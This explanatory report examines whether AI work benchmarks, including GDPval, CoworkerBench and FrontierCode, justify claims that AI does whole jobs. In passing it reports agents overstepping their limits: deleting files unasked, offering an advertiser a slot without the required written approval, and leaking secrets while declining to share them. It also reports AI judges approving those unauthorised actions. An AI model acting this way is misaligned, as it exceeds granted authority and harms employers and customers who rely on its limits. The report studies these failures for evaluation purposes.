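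APEX-Agents and JobBench use a language model to grade work against a rubric, a written list of yes-or-no criteria. An APEX-Agents task has four criteria on average, such as whether a ratio is correct, and the system passes only if it meets all of them. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched experts' verdicts on 98.5 per cent of 747 criteria that the researchers checked. JobBench has about 36 criteria per task and groups them into chains that each follow the reasoning behind one conclusion. A chain earns credit only if the system meets every criterion in it, so a correct figure from a wrong inference earns nothing.

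Rubrics make grading cheap and consistent, but they catch only the faults their writers thought of. Vidgen and colleagues searched separately for deleted files and found that agents had deleted some in 36 of 30,720 runs, though no task had asked for it. Checking for the right share price would not reveal these deletions. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for freelance projects and gave them up because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

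A model that compares whole pieces of work is a riskier judge than one that checks facts. The organisation's update on the Remote Labor Index, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, describes an attempt to build one. The developers tuned an automated judge until its pass rate matched the human evaluators' on older models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the automated judge |
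|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, so a buyer could use it to tell which of two systems is stronger, but not how much of the work either one does properly. In one project, for example, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look.

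An auditor should therefore ask whether people or a model did the grading. If a model did, the vendor should be able to show that model's error rate in grading the current version of the system, because the automated judge above was accurate on the older models but wrong by a factor of two or three on the new ones.

### How fast the scores have risen

| Test | What the score counts | Best scores |
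|---|---|---|
| GDPval | outputs as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% (September 2025), 74% (February 2026), 84.9% (April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | projects completed as well as by the freelancer, or better | 2.5% (October 2025), 4% (February 2026), 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents | tasks that meet every criterion on a single try | 24.0% (January 2026), 30% (February 2026) |
| JobBench | average share of the available credit | 45.9% (May 2026) |

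Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval when OpenAI introduced it, which is some reassurance that OpenAI had not tailored the test to its own models. GPT-5.2 Pro had taken the lead by the time of Brand and Burnham's review. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the 84.9 per cent rate for GPT-5.5 and 83.0 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.4. If OpenAI used the same 220 tasks as before, the gap is about four tasks, which is too small to mean much.

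OpenAI then stopped putting this figure in its main launch tables. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead reports GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It gives models Elo ratings based on head-to-head comparisons between them. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rating of 1,748, and Claude Fable 5 has 1,760. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA uses no human work, so its ratings cannot show how close either model is to a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch page, has no row for either version of GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called the omission odd, given that OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work.

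The omission may be innocent, since a test on which models already win or tie 85 per cent of the time no longer separates them well, and OpenAI did publish results on other tests of professional work. But a company that chooses which tests to report can also choose when to stop reporting one, so an auditor should ask a vendor for the missing number.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose in less than a year from the equivalent of six projects out of 240 to about 38. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher figure in mid-2026, nearly double the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

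Some of that rise came from better testing. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The published scores do not separate the effect of these changes from that of better models. The difference matters little to someone deciding whether AI can do a freelance animator's work today, because a buyer can also use better tools. It matters more for a forecast, because fixing a weak set-up raises scores only once.

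The length of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. In GDPval's first results, win rates fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall with the time a person needed. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. An auditor can't assume that a system will manage a three-minute call because it can handle a report that takes a person a day.

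### What a win-or-tie rate means and leaves out

A win-or-tie rate of 74 per cent means that a judge rated the AI's output at least as good as one professional's in 74 per cent of comparisons. It does not measure the share of tasks the AI can do, because a losing output may still be usable and a winning one may have been compared with poor human work.

The rate also does not show how many of the good results were ties. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent consisted of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. Another version of GPT-5.2 had 71 per cent, with 50 per cent wins and 21 per cent ties. The rates are close, but graders preferred the Pro version's work to the professional's more often.

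Nor does 50 per cent mean equality. Suppose two equally good professionals do the same tasks and graders call a share *t* of the comparisons a tie. Each of them wins half of the remaining comparisons, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

*t* + (1 − *t*) ÷ 2 = (1 + *t*) ÷ 2.

With 14 per cent ties, a model equals the professionals when it wins or ties 57 per cent of comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, so on these tasks graders preferred its work to an experienced professional's more often than not.

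The severity of the worst outputs matters most to a caller with a gas leak. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's work. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. In about 23 per cent of ratings, the professionals thought the AI's output was better, which fits the disagreement among graders. About 29 per cent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

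GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 per cent, so at most 61 per cent of its outputs lost. Up to about 18 per cent of all its outputs were therefore unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29), and up to about 2 per cent were catastrophic. These ratings are from 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The table for GPT-5.5 gives only the combined rate, so the severity of the remaining 15 per cent is unknown. It could be milder if newer models no longer make dangerous mistakes, or harsher if the remaining mistakes are the hardest to eliminate.

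The professionals' work did not go through the same check, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the AI. Professionals also give wrong diagnoses and insult customers, so an auditor who measures severe errors should measure them for both the AI and the professionals.

Somebody also has to find the bad outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional needs to review an AI's attempt and redo the task if the attempt is not good enough:

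expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time to review its output, *w* is its win rate and *H* is the time a professional would need without it. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 needed only four or five minutes, which made it 90 times as fast as a person if nobody checked the work. With *w* at 0.39, the expected time was about 360 minutes, so the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as a professional working alone. Raising *w* to 0.85, with everything else unchanged, would make it about 2.3 times as fast. That would be a large saving, but a person would still review every output. The intervention rate would therefore be 100 per cent, and a claim that the system does the job would fail however good its win rate was.

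### What one occupation's sample can support

Patwardhan and colleagues found that all models did poorly in some occupations, while several came close to professionals in others. An average over all 44 occupations can hide these differences, so the utility's auditor would want the result for customer service representatives alone. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, five of them public.

Suppose the system wins or ties on all five. To find out how much this proves, one can ask how low its true success rate could be while still giving a perfect score a reasonable chance. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* successes in *n* tasks is *p*ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound:

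*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five tasks this is 0.55, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A system that fails 45 per cent of the time would still score five out of five about once in twenty tests. The table gives the bound for other sample sizes:

| Tasks, all successful | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 (GDPval, public tasks per occupation) | 55% |
| 30 (GDPval, all tasks per occupation) | 90% |
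| 59 | 95% |
| 160 (APEX-Agents, tasks per profession) | 98% |
| 299 | 99% |

Failures reduce the bound quickly. Four successes out of five support a lower bound of only about 34 per cent on the true success rate, and 25 out of 30 support one of about 68 per cent. JobBench has fewer than four tasks per occupation on average, so its results for a single occupation are weak evidence. APEX-Agents covers only three professions but has 160 tasks in each.

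GDPval's three attempts per task and three graders per attempt produce 45 verdicts on an occupation's five public tasks. The repetition makes the result on those five tasks more reliable, but it adds no information about how the system would do on the occupation's other tasks.

The calculation may also overstate what a score shows, because it assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the job. Professionals chose GDPval's tasks and may have left out work that is hard to put in writing. If so, a perfect score would support a claim only about the kind of work they chose. One GDPval task, which Brand and Burnham summarise, is to write an email answering an inquiry about the Thrift Savings Plan, a US government retirement scheme. Thirty such tasks would give the utility no evidence of how the system handles leak reports.

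The bounds also apply to a vendor's private test. To show that its agent answers at least 95 per cent of billing questions correctly, the utility would need 59 randomly chosen questions answered without an error, or more if the agent gets one wrong. Testing several hundred is realistic when each takes a few minutes to grade. It is much harder for a lawyer's or an architect's work, where an expert may need an hour or more for each comparison. The time this takes is the main reason the public tests have so few tasks per occupation.

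### Good samples and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham expected AI systems to become more useful in practice as they improved on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, but they did not think that top scores would mean the automation of whole professions. They predicted that people would delegate more tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning and checking its work, much as programmers had begun to do. They compared the three tests with SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that also covers a narrow part of the job.

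Scores have risen a lot since that review, and the point about weak tools applies less now that the set-ups have improved. The point about isolated tasks still stands because it concerns the design of the tests, not the scores. These tests don't measure whether a system can learn a company's procedures and ask sensible questions. It is reasonable to guess that a system good enough to beat professionals at day-long tasks can do both, but newer tests such as CoworkerBench are meant to measure these abilities directly.

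Testing a piece of work in isolation from the rest of the job matters more in some jobs than in others. A freelance illustrator receives a brief, delivers a file and often has no further dealings with the client, so the Remote Labor Index comes close to testing the job itself. A similar test covers less of a job at a bank or law firm.

The first version of GDPval covers hardly any of the work that the utility's representatives do. Patwardhan and colleagues write that it leaves out manual work, tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, access to personal data, the use of a company's own software, and communication between people. An ordinary call about a household bill involves a customer's personal data, the utility's billing system and a conversation.

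## The work between tasks, and doing it right every time

A representative who answers every billing question well can still do the job badly, by promising a refund that only a supervisor may grant, or by handling the same kind of request correctly one day and wrongly the next. Both failings fall under Premise 3, that the system does the job's tasks together and repeatedly, among other people. Work-sample tests are weak evidence about either, because the system handles one self-contained request alone.

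### Why firms hire for bundles

The economist Luis Garicano gave this argument its slogan in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* (2026), a response to forecasts of mass job losses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast that AI would eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Garicano assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do many of the tasks in those jobs. But firms hire for bundles of tasks, he writes, and what happens to a job depends on how much it costs to separate one task from the rest.

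He calls a bundle weak when its tasks are easy to separate. Booking flights was easy to split off from the rest of a travel agent's work, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its dot-com peak. Accountants have a strong bundle, since they apply tax law to one client's circumstances, sign audits that banks rely on and carry the legal risk. A 2013 study estimated a 94 per cent probability that their work would be automated. A decade later the United States had 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections showed another 5 per cent growth by 2034.

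Garicano also points out that the remaining travel agents earn more, relative to other workers, than agents did in 2000. This is weaker evidence because, as a reader replied on Silicon Continent, the average would also rise if the worst-paid agents had left.

He names three conditions that make a bundle strong:

- Nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a fault may uncover a much worse problem with the account.
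- Doing one task makes a worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
- Several contributors produce one result, and nobody can separate their shares. If AI drafts a document that a person signs, and the document is wrong, it is unclear who is to blame.

Unpredictable demand is the condition that matters most in a call centre. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed people to recognise what customers left unsaid and to prevent exchanges that end up on social media. A senior manager there thought separating this work from routine calls would require too much switching between AI and staff. This is one manager's opinion of one system, and a better model would need fewer switches.

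Splitting a bundle of tasks between a person and an AI model can also cancel the time saved. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it, until a model takes over the writing. If the programmer debugs the model's unfamiliar code at half the speed, debugging fills the whole day and the model saves no time.

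Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model the idea using a job with two tasks. AI either helps with one task while a person keeps both, or does one task alone and leaves the other to the person. The job gets narrower when the bundle is weak, but when it is strong the person keeps the whole job and does it better.

Garicano's other argument concerns authority. A building contract may fix the completion date but not what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Somebody has to decide, and the others have to accept it. Economists use "residual decision rights" for the authority to settle matters that no contract covers. Garicano thinks people must hold these rights for now, because a person can be sued, dismissed or publicly blamed. He accepts that AI could in principle acquire such standing if courts, registries and licensing bodies adapted. If representatives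 used to decide some matters on their own authority, an auditor has to find out who decides them now, but doesn't have to settle whether AI could acquire that standing.

### Redrawing the job

Employers created these bundles of tasks and can change them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen, modelling production as a sequence of steps. A person who uses AI for a single step has to check the output of that step. If AI does several consecutive steps, each using the output of the one before, the person checks only the final output. For example, a data scientist might define the question, let AI fetch and analyse the data and draft a report, then check the draft and present the findings.

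Because a chain of AI steps needs only one check, it can be worthwhile to give AI a step that a person would do better. Taking that step back would break the chain and add another check. But longer chains are less reliable. If AI gets each of three steps right 95 per cent of the time, independently, the final draft is right only 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). Longer chains are therefore worthwhile only once models are reliable enough, and Demirer and colleagues expect little reorganisation for a while, then a sudden change in how work is divided.

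To test the theory, they linked O*NET tasks to records of how people use Anthropic's models. The steps done by AI tended to be consecutive. AI did a smaller share of the steps in occupations where the steps suited to AI were scattered among other work, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. A GPT model had ordered each occupation's tasks, so these findings depend on how closely that order matches real work.

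In a phone call, looking up a record, explaining a charge and calming the caller alternate within minutes, which leaves little room for a chain of steps with a check at the end. Demirer and colleagues discuss private tutoring as a similar case, and expect AI to enter it by taking over the entire exchange once it is good enough. Voice agents are an attempt to do the same with phone calls.

Others describe how employers might regroup the tasks that AI leaves to people. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans imagines a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital could create one broad role that combines advising other doctors with supervising the model, or give these tasks to two specialists. British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* expects firms to move the tasks that are hard to automate into new roles. Using a formal model in *Endogenous Task Bundling,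 Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that a strong bundle can save a senior job while the junior role that used to do the automated task disappears.

Garicano's own position allows for this. In a conversation that Coy recounts in *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano described a threshold below which AI is an assistant and above which it takes over completely. He thinks the threshold is higher for messier work.

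An auditor doesn't need to settle the two sides' disagreement about the future of employment, but redrawing a job changes the claim being audited. Suppose the utility moves disputed bills, payment plans and the other tasks that its voice agent handles badly to a new team. The agent might then do 100 per cent of the redrawn job while still covering only 55 per cent, by time, of what household representatives used to do. The utility could then truthfully claim that the agent does the job of its first-line team, but not that it does the job of its representatives. Redrawing also creates the work of sorting calls, even when a caller who rings to change an address mentions a smell of gas just before hanging up.

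### Difficulty that comes from other people

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty is what makes a task hard when the worker already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to obtain these from other people. In the paper's example, a human resources employee has to establish colleagues' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, some of the information is confidential, and a deadline is close.

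A study of 522 prominent AI benchmarks found that only 118 (23 per cent) were described as including any organisational feature, such as scattered information, divided authority or conflicting interests. Where authority appeared, it was usually a written policy to follow. Work with colleagues was almost absent.

Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, and Mercor also built a test to fill the gap. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a position in a simulated organisation for one working day. The agent starts with a name, a job title and a folder containing the firm's handbook and notes on current work. Nobody assigns it a task, but it finds unfinished work in its inbox, and more arrives by mail, chat and calendar during the day.

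The benchmark has 100 of these days, which the researchers call tasks, in 60 occupations from customer service to auditing. Language models play the 482 colleagues, each with a role, some degree of authority and goals that may conflict with the agent's work. For example, a senior colleague may press for a change that only someone else can order.

Software controls the clock and when colleagues act. Every turn takes 30 simulated seconds, whichever model the agent runs on, so a model doesn't miss deadlines just because it is slow. Colleagues speak only when the agent contacts them or a script prompts them, and the researchers discard any run in which a scripted event fails to happen.

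The same model that plays the colleagues then grades the day against a list of checks. There are 566 checks in total, of which 28.6 per cent cover things the agent must not do and the rest cover things it must do. A run passes only if the agent passes every check. To make this fair, the researchers recorded where the agent could have learned of each requirement in its files or messages. They also made sure that a correct sample day passed every check, and that about seven deliberately wrong versions per task failed the checks written for them.

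Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100. At least one of four leading models had failed each of these tasks at least once, and all four had failed 46 of them. Pass rates are therefore probably lower than they would be on randomly chosen ordinary days.

### The replacement slot

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local football show, and an advertiser writes to ask whether the show is still on, because her club's supporters are gathering to watch it. The agent has to rebuild the schedule and tell everyone affected. It must not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The agent could have learned this rule from the advertiser's contract in its files.

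OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, did this day three times. It passed all 12 checks on one run and 11 on another, where its only failure was offering a slot without approval. On the remaining run it passed nine. It updated the listings and informed the other departments, but it also offered a slot that the advertiser assumed was available. Later that afternoon it asked her to tell the supporters that the plan was off.

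On average, agents passed 92.8 per cent of the 238 technical checks and 69.7 per cent of the 328 organisational ones. They passed 61.3 per cent of the 74 organisational checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private. The most common failure on those 74 checks was refusing to reveal a secret but giving it away in the wording of the refusal.

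The best agents usually fail for organisational reasons alone. In 79 per cent of the failed runs by the three strongest configurations (a model at a given level of reasoning effort), the agent passed every technical check. More reasoning cut failures to do something required by 30 per cent, but cut failures to hold back by only 10 per cent. For a utility, paying for more reasoning would get more letters sent on time but do much less to stop the agent promising credits it has no right to grant.

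Barres and colleagues then asked five leading models to read transcripts of the runs without the checks and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five approved more than half of the failed runs. The models approved the two runs with the unapproved slot in all 30 readings, and one model explained that the slot was the agent's "to schedule". An auditor should therefore be wary of a vendor that has a model review its agent's work without a written list of what the agent may and may not do.

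One weakness of the whole-run score is that it counts every lapse equally. A late status update fails a run just as an unauthorised promise does, although only the promise may cost the employer money. An auditor who uses this method should report serious lapses separately.

### How professionals did on the same days

An agent that fails a third of these days might still do better than the people in the job. Barres and colleagues had 54 US professionals from business and financial operations take the agent's place on 36 of the 100 tasks. The professionals had five to ten years' experience, and most had managed people. On a set of eight tasks, those working alone passed 39.6 per cent of the checks and completed 6.2 per cent of days without a lapse. With an AI assistant, the figures were 59.6 and 24.4 per cent. For GPT-6.2 Astra working alone on the same eight tasks, they were 79.1 and 54.0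 per cent.

A comparison on 27 tasks, using the same checks for people and agents, gives these pass rates:

| Type of check | Professionals | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organisational, other than discretion | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The professionals had just arrived at an unfamiliar company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so they had at most an hour for a full day. They had an AI assistant on about two-thirds of the days in the table, but it couldn't open spreadsheets or documents. They were asked about 286 of the checks they missed, and said they would, or probably would, have got 204 of them right in their own job. Barres and colleagues treat the scores as a minimum. The scores are good evidence that the tasks are difficult for a newcomer in a hurry, but poor evidence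 about an experienced programming director, who would already know who sells the airtime.

The professionals in the study also overestimated their own scores by 27 percentage points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to how well they had done. An auditor who asks staff whether they do better than the AI should expect similarly unreliable answers.

### What a simulated office leaves out

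Simulated colleagues may be more patient or more cooperative than real ones. Participants in the study found the simulated colleagues terser and more formal, and thought the rules about hierarchy were stricter than at their own workplaces, though they still rated the realism of the days 3.8 out of 5. Barres and colleagues replaced the model that simulated the coworkers with two others on 30 of the tasks and found no significant change in any agent's pass rate. With so few tasks, they could have missed a change of ten points.

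The grading model errs in the agents' favour. Two human reviewers judged 150 earlier runs and, after discussing their verdicts, rejected eight of the 73 that the model had passed. Such errors would make the published pass rates too high, but the tasks were chosen to be difficult, which makes the rates too low as an estimate for ordinary work. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Each CoworkerBench task also lasts one simulated day. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers a result from work that stays open until other people approve it, add to it or report something new. A disputed bill at the utility is open work, because it may wait two weeks for a meter inspection that could change the answer. An agent can pass every one-day task without showing that it would remember the case two weeks later. CoworkerBench also runs on mail,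 chat and files, so it does not test a voice agent on the telephone.

### Once in three attempts, or every time

A customer gets one attempt. Benchmarks that run each task several times can hide this, because they can count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Barres and colleagues therefore report two measures, which they take from an earlier benchmark called τ-bench:

- pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves in at least one of k separate attempts.
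- pass^k is the share of tasks that it solves in all k.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved 68.2 per cent of tasks on a single run, averaged over all its attempts. If every task had that same chance of success on every run, independently, the agent would solve 0.682³ of the tasks three times out of three, and 1 − 0.318³ at least once. The actual results were quite different:

| | Expected from 68.2% | Observed |
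|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three runs (pass^3) | 32% | 50.0% |
| Solved at least once (pass@3) | 97% | 84.0% |

The observed figures cover the 94 tasks with three graded runs. The agent solved 47 of these every time, 32 sometimes and 15 never, so its failures clustered on particular tasks. An agent that always solved half the tasks and had a 36 per cent chance of solving each of the others on any run would have similar figures, with a single-run rate of 68 per cent, a pass^3 of about 52 per cent and a pass@3 of about 87 per cent.

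Clustering helps an employer who can tell the groups apart in advance, because the employer can give the agent the tasks it always gets right and give people the rest. The 32 tasks with mixed results are the dangerous ones, because an agent that succeeds in a demonstration may fail the same request a week later. In half of these tasks, the agent did something forbidden in at least one failing run.

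Three successes are also weak evidence that a task belongs in the safe group. An agent that gets a task right 70 per cent of the time will succeed three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). By the formula used for work samples, three successes in three attempts give a lower bound of only 37 per cent on the true success rate for that task. The utility's agent will answer the same kind of question thousands of times, so an auditor should repeat the most important cases far more than three times.

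Reliability also differs widely between systems. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 81.0 per cent of tasks at least once, close to GPT-6.2 Astra, but only 36.0 per cent every time. Devin, a commercial agent from Cognition, solved 63.6 per cent at least once and 11.1 per cent every time when it ran on Claude Opus 5.5. A vendor that quotes only the best of several attempts can make such products look much more alike than they are.

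All these numbers are rising quickly. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 20.3 per cent of the same tasks on a single run, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's score in November. An auditor should therefore give the date of every reliability figure.

### How small errors add up

An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time sounds dependable. If it handles 20 requests a day and its errors are independent, the chance of a day without any error is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. The table gives the chance for other accuracy rates and workloads:

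| Accuracy per request | 20 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

This calculation is appropriate when one mistake spoils the whole result. Moving a household to a new address might involve closing one account, recording a final meter reading, transferring a credit and opening another account, and an error in any step leaves the customer with a wrong bill. The calculation is misleading when the requests are separate. If the agent gets one of 20 unrelated calls wrong, the other 19 customers still have the right answer, so the 1 per cent error rate describes the service better than the 18 per cent chance of at least one error among the 20.

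Errors are rarely independent either, as the clustering in CoworkerBench shows. With 99 per cent accuracy on each of 20 requests a day, the chance of a perfect day could be as low as 80 per cent, if no two errors fell on the same day, or as high as 99 per cent, if errors occurred only on days when all 20 requests failed. An agent that fails only when the billing system is down would have many perfect days and a few terrible ones, which for a utility might be the days with storms.

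If someone catches and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, the chance of a day without a harmful error rises from 82 to 98 per cent. But this requires people to check the work, which counts towards the intervention rate, and it does not help once a promise has reached a customer.

The same calculation applies to people. A representative who is right 99 per cent of the time also gets through just 82 per cent of days without an error, so the figure counts against an agent only if the staff it replaces were more accurate.

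## Why test scores and results at work diverge

An agent that gets 99 per cent of prepared requests right may do better or worse with real callers. Premise 4 is that test performance transfers to the workplace. Employers have the same problem when they test job applicants, and psychologists have studied it for decades.

### What makes a test valid

Psychologists call a test valid if it supports the conclusion that someone wants to draw from it. They distinguish several kinds of validity, and three of them help with claims about AI:

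- Content validity means that the test resembles the job. A test for the utility's representatives has it if the cases match the job analysis, including disputed bills, payment plans and leak reports.
- Criterion validity means that scores go with results on the job, such as supervisors' ratings. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.
- Predictive validity is criterion validity over time. The test comes first, and the scores forecast later results.

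An auditor can judge content validity by reading the test next to the task list, but the other two need data from work.

Work-sample tests have good content validity because they consist of pieces of the job, but they predict job performance less accurately than one might expect. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between scores and performance at 0.54, the highest of any method they reviewed. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put it at 0.33. Employers see the job performance only of people they hired, and if all of those people scored well, a test seems to predict performance less accurately than it would among all applicants. Earlier researchers had raised their figures to allow for this, often by too much, which is partly why Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates for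 most methods.

With a correlation of 0.33, a person who scores in the top half on the test has about a 61 per cent chance of being in the top half at work, if both measures follow a normal distribution. That is modestly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, but even the best method in the revised ranking, the structured interview, had a correlation of only 0.42.

These figures describe differences between people and don't carry over to software. An AI agent's performance could be easier to predict, because it isn't affected by poor motivation or quarrels with a manager. It could also be harder to predict, because AI models' abilities are more uneven than those of people, whose skill at one task is often a guide to their skill at another. For example, an employer can usually assume that an applicant who writes a good letter will understand a phone call.

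An auditor also can't tell from a correlation whether a test overstates agents' accuracy. A test could rank agents well and still score them all too high, as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge did. Even a test with perfect criterion validity could overstate every agent's accuracy by 20 points, which would mislead a utility that has promised a maximum rate of wrong answers.

The equivalent study for AI would score several dozen agents on one test, put each to work on comparable cases, and compare the scores with results some months later. It would be hard to arrange because employers would have to deploy agents that had scored badly, as the scores of the best ones alone would differ too little. Many products also run on the same few models, and vendors would change them during the study. An easier design uses one agent and many kinds of request. The utility could test its agent on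 40 kinds of call, then check whether those it handled worst in the test also produced the most wrong answers at work.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how closely test scores and results at work are related for a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closer than most. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A leading score evidently did not guarantee acceptable work at Epoch AI, but six models are too few to show how closely scores and results are related.

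### Code that passes and code that people accept

The evidence is best for software, because open-source projects publish their code and have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes, called patches, to merge. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 of these projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch. Automatic tests that the model cannot see, rather than maintainers, then determine whether the patch passes.

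METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches written by AI and 47 written by people, without telling them which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted scores 50 per cent.

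After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without it. The projects would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the reported problem.

The maintainers also rejected many human patches, so their standards may have been too strict. To check this, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met this looser standard, but the models' results were still only about half as high as on the automatic tests.

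The size of the gap may have changed since, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The tasks were also small. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, against more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison that used 18 tasks, one model and METR's own reviewers. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Each model also had only one attempt, while human developers revise their work after comments. But in an audit of a claim that an agent works alone, a round of comments from a colleague counts as an intervention.

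Cognition, the maker of Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some of a task's criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. The other criteria, such as style and readability, only raise or lower the score. Automatic tests check most of the blockers about correct behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault.

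One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was identical, so an ordinary test would pass it. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this kind of flaw grounds for rejecting the code. A voice agent could make a similar mistake by giving a caller the right refund but recording it in a way that the next representative misreads.

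Cognition raised the standard in October with Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and 43 per cent more blocking criteria. The same models did worse on it:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
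| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 came third of eight models on the old version and sixth on the new one. Products that score similarly on an easier test can therefore score very differently when the reviewer is stricter.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in November. Refused patches score zero and accepted ones score at most 100 per cent, so the share of the model's patches that clears every blocker must be at least 49.1 per cent and is probably higher. The score therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1 per cent of the patches. The tasks are also harder than a typical day's work.

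Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* therefore carries the label "Not enough info". An auditor given a score from a private test has to trust the organisation that ran it, and Cognition sells a product in the market it measures.

### Problems that models had seen, and tests that were wrong

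OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems, one that makes scores too high and one that makes them too low.

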